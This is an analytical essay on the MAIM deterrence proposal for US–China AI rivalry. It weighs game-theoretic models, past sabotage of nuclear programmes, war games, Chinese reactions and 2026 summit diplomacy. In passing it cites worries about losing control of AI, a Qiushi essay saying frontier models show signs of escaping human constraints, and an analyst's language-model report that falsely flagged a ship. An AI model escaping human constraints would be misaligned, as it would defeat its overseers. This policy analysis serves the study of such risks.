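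Abraham and colleagues reach a related result with a more formal model, in which two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance of finishing first is *x*, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents risks such as losing control of the AI. A country that accelerates while its rival is careful therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*.

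If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual racing remains stable too, because each country still prefers to accelerate if it expects the other to. The model does not include sabotage. A threat to sabotage whichever country accelerates would presumably raise *x* and make restraint more attractive. But unless the careful country became at least as likely as its rival to finish first, both could remain stuck in a race. Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint would require each country to be able to verify what the other was doing.

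*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage in its games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, yet both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds accumulating risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intended. The simplest game gives some support to the forecast that states will turn to sabotage, but the countries in it carry out the sabotage, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope it will remain mostly a threat.

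### How likely is an American retreat?

Delaney's three estimates (70%, 60% and 60%) imply about a 25% chance that Chinese attacks would seriously delay American AI and that Washington would then back down. They also imply about a 17% chance that the attacks would cause such a delay but the United States would not back down, leaving two nuclear powers in a continuing confrontation.

Delaney calls his three premises "largely independent". They don't need to be, because he estimates the second and third on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. But a single policy can change more than one of the estimates. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to respond forcefully. A convincing American promise of massive retaliation would therefore lower both the chance of serious attacks and the chance that Washington backs down after one. The 25% figure depends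 on policies that MAIM, or a response to it, would change.

### Doing without the threat

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines a mutual pledge not to pre-empt with a broad effort to make American AI and American society harder to disable. He asked ChatGPT to summarise the plan and endorsed the summary, including its warning that threats of disruption could encourage "secrecy, arms racing, and crisis instability". He also objects that MAIM makes the first strike part of the system, whereas nuclear peace depended on ruling it out.

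The plan relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. If that is wrong, a government that had pledged not to pre-empt would have to stand by while its rival overtook it. The plan would also be hard for both countries to follow at once. Each would try to learn as much as possible about the other's AI while hiding and dispersing its own, and the better they hid it, the less either would know about the other's.

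Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy depends less on a rival's good faith. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to keep options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Both designs depend on resilience, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Whether Beijing would see it that way depends on what it fears. If Chinese leaders expect gradual progress, they have little reason to sabotage American datacentres and lose little when the United States hardens them. If they fear a sudden American breakthrough, they rely on being able to sabotage those datacentres to avoid domination, and hardening takes that ability away. In terms of the worked example, hardening makes it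 safer for the United States to hold back but also safer for it to race, which raises China's chance of being overtaken.

Some kinds of resilience should alarm a rival less than others. Mazarr's plan includes protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for disasters, which would help Americans survive an AI-enabled attack without making a US bid for dominance harder to stop. A Chinese planner would find it much harder to accept fortified datacentres whose owners could begin recursive AI self-improvement at any time.

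## What do past sabotage, war games and US–China relations show?

No government has publicly adopted MAIM, so nobody can observe its effect on relations between the United States and China. Mazarr remarked in early 2026 that neither side seemed to be thinking in those terms. In its critique, MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, there is no sign yet of threats or sabotage meant to stop a rival's AI progress. The sabotage may be secret, or both governments may think superintelligence is still far off. The available evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, war games, and how the two countries have handled other disputes over AI.

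Similar ideas have been gaining ground in Washington. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, advised the US government to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China developed it first. Stokes wants officials to consider even military strikes on Chinese datacentres. This is one think tank's advice, and it differs from MAIM because none of its main recommendations would have the United States accept a matching limit on its own AI.

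### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, an unfinished French-built reactor outside Baghdad. Advocates of preventive force have often cited the raid as a success. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources and found that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but also triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet within a decade it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, quote her conclusion that the raid's most important consequence was to transform and intensify Iraq's efforts.

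According to RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012), Saddam Hussein set up the secret programme three months after the raid, funded it well and kept it away from international inspectors. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that Israel gained much time, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

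Critics of MAIM predict the same reaction from a threatened AI power. But Iraq was reacting to an actual attack, and MAIM is supposed to make attacks unnecessary. After the raid, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, also declared publicly that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, so historians cannot easily separate the bombing's effect on Iraq's response from that of the declared doctrine.

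Syria may be a counter-example. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that American and Israeli intelligence had identified as a reactor. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt it. Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor, so Bashar al-Assad never had to respond to a public humiliation. This fits the argument that a rival can back down more easily when nobody has threatened it in public. But Syria might have tried to build another reactor if civil war had not broken out in 2011.

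The closest precedent for covert sabotage of an AI project is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing operators normal readings, so that the damage would look like ordinary mechanical failure. MIRI's critique estimates that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran kept enriching uranium. Because the sabotage was disguised, Iran could not have taken it as a warning to change course until someone discovered the worm.

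Hendrycks and Khoja modelled MAIM on American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and those efforts have since gone much further. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In a larger war in 2026, the US military hit more than 13,000 targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Iran bombed Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that March. Yet Perry World House (2026) judged in November that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and coerce Tehran into negotiating away its programme had so far not succeeded.

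The Iranian case is poor evidence that repeated sabotage keeps a dispute contained. The two sides were at war about fifteen years after the computer worm, although they had many other reasons to fight. Defenders of MAIM can still argue that the pressure on Iran delayed a bomb, and MAIM too is meant only to buy time.

### The attack on China that never came

The American plans of the early 1960s involved the same two countries as MAIM. In 1963, the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about joint action against China's nuclear programme, but the Soviets were not interested. In September 1964, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the following month.

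Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the plans show a temptation to attack, but the United States did not attack, even though it had an enormous nuclear arsenal and China had no nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, surveyed cases in which countries bombed nuclear facilities or considered doing so, and found that such attacks are relatively rare. This history counts somewhat against descriptive MAIM, because a state that attacked a rival's AI projects today would have to be bolder than the United States was then, against a much more dangerous opponent.

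In most of the other cases, a strong state attacked a weaker one. Iraq and Syria could do little to Israel in return. China could retaliate against American datacentres and has nuclear weapons, so each government should be more reluctant to attack than Israel was, but an attack would be more dangerous.

Osirak was also a single reactor, whereas Mazarr thinks that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets and that neither country could do so without nuclear weapons. Destroying fewer might still be worthwhile. Iraq could spend ten years recovering, but a state close to superintelligence might lose the race if sabotage delayed it by a year. In this respect, a successful attack would probably achieve more than the nuclear cases suggest.

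Finally, Israel kept its own nuclear arsenal while bombing other countries' reactors. Under MAIM, the state making the threat is supposed to hold back too, but none of the targets of these attacks were offered that. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence about one-sided coercion than about a mutual standoff. It would apply more directly if Washington threatened Chinese projects while letting American ones continue.

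### War games

In MIRI's critique, Abecassis describes two tabletop war games, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which players represent the United States and China in a race for advanced AI. The players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. AI development slowed on both sides but continued. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted it, although he calls this a limited sample.

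Abecassis describes the result as a stable dynamic. The players settled into a continuing covert conflict and, as in Root's simplest game, carried out sabotage instead of just threatening it. If real governments did the same, they could avoid war for years while regularly giving each other new reasons for resentment.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes another game, a board game in which teams typically play governments and technology companies. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop whoever is ahead from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. They also found that disrupting the semiconductor supply slowed AI progress but did not stop it, and made the situation less stable.

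Players' beliefs about AI seem to strongly influence how they respond to a crisis. In the AI crisis exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. So if an American declaration did teach Beijing to fear superintelligence, it might also make Chinese leaders more willing to sabotage American projects.

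These war games are imperfect evidence because their designers decide how well sabotage works and their players risk nothing by escalating. The finding that sabotage slows AI but never stops it may partly reflect the rules. A more useful test, which none of these exercises ran, would repeat the same scenario with a declared policy of sabotage in some runs, private warnings in others and no warning in the rest.

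A simulation from the 2010s shows how an attempt at assurance can cause alarm, although it did not involve AI. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls helping to organise a closed-door exercise with American and Chinese participants. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team was deeply alarmed, because it thought the carrier was now well placed to launch attacks and harder to hit.

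Some measures meant to stabilise MAIM could cause the same confusion. If American companies moved their datacentres to remote places, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, a Chinese planner might conclude that the United States was preparing to withstand an attack, perhaps because it was about to bid for dominance.

False intelligence has already caused a dangerous moment outside a simulation. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN story about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model in spring 2026 to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The mistake resembles the false alarms that Arnold fears, although nobody was threatening an AI project.

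### Chinese views of MAIM and superintelligence

Public Chinese reactions to MAIM are hard to find in either Chinese or English. China-US Focus' *The AI Arms Race, the "TikTok Model," and Mutually Assured Survival* presents the views of Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, who wants a shift from mutually assured destruction to "Mutually Assured Survival". There is no evidence that he had MAIM in mind, though the phrase sounds like a reply to it.

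The silence could mean that Chinese officials have not noticed the idea, do not take it seriously, or prefer to discuss it in private. Critics and defenders are therefore both guessing when they predict how Beijing would react to an American declaration.

There is more evidence about how Chinese experts see superintelligence itself. In early 2026, Mazarr judged that they did not see a moment of decisive disadvantage approaching. By August, CNAS found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities, although it was not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley and might never become one. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly, could even threaten human survival.

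The *Qiushi* essay weakens the argument that Beijing would first learn about these dangers from an American threat. But it does not contradict Mazarr, because he was writing about the fear of falling decisively behind the United States, whereas the essay warns about AI that nobody controls. A government that fears uncontrolled AI might welcome limits on intelligence recursion, particularly if they applied to everyone, but it would not necessarily accept American sabotage as the way to enforce them.

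AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 China's State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. Chen treated the war as evidence that AI is changing warfare, while American writers may cite Iran as a reassuring example of deterrence by denial.

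Chinese commentary on existing American pressure offers another clue. An article from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), which presents the views of its deputy director, Cai Cuihong, describes nearly a decade of intensifying pressure on China's technology industries under three American administrations. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus in China that further controls will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency.

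People who already believe the US has long been trying to contain China would probably see a threat of sabotage as the next step. Their prediction that pressure will backfire is weaker evidence, because a government under pressure has an incentive to make its rival think so.

### Talks in 2026

Relations on AI improved in at least one respect after Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They also endorsed "strategic stability", but *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and finds that the two governments meant different things by the term.

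At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the agreements include no way to enforce or verify them and would not restrain AI development in either country. She regards them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. MAIM would need such measures too, but they are much weaker than inspections.

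Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Before the meeting, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the planned dialogue would include sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

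Experts from the two countries have gone into more detail. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. In September 2026, two participants published proposals. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and protections for critical infrastructure, including energy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

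Their red lines mostly concern how a country uses AI, whereas MAIM's would limit what AI it may build. The two approaches could also conflict, because an attack on a Chinese datacentre's power supply might be a maiming attack under MAIM and violate the protection that Jiang wants for energy.

Under MAIM, a government could use a hotline to ask whether a failed training run was an accident or an attack, but this would help only if each side had some reason to believe the other's answers. A state secretly sabotaging its rival's AI would have to lie or refuse to reply, and after one such lie was exposed, even honest denials would be much less credible. Existing hotlines already have problems, as when Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts during the February 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon.

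*Superintelligence Strategy* did not prevent the US and Chinese governments from talking in 2026. This is weak evidence of what an official declaration would do, because Beijing can ignore a paper by three private citizens much more easily than a threat from the White House.

### Other reasons for hostility

Even if a government adopted MAIM, its effect would be hard to separate from that of the two countries' other disputes. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left disagreements over chips and export controls unresolved. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas datacentres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. In September, three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale"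 distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Bessent also said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials could conclude from this, even without MAIM, that the United States intended to stay ahead.

The strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend also includes export controls, which makes the effect of a sabotage threat even harder to measure. Export controls give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips and depend less on foreign technology, which companies might also do to prepare for sabotage. Better evidence would be China dispersing or concealing its datacentres after the United States declared such a threat, particularly if Chinese officials cited the threat as their reason.
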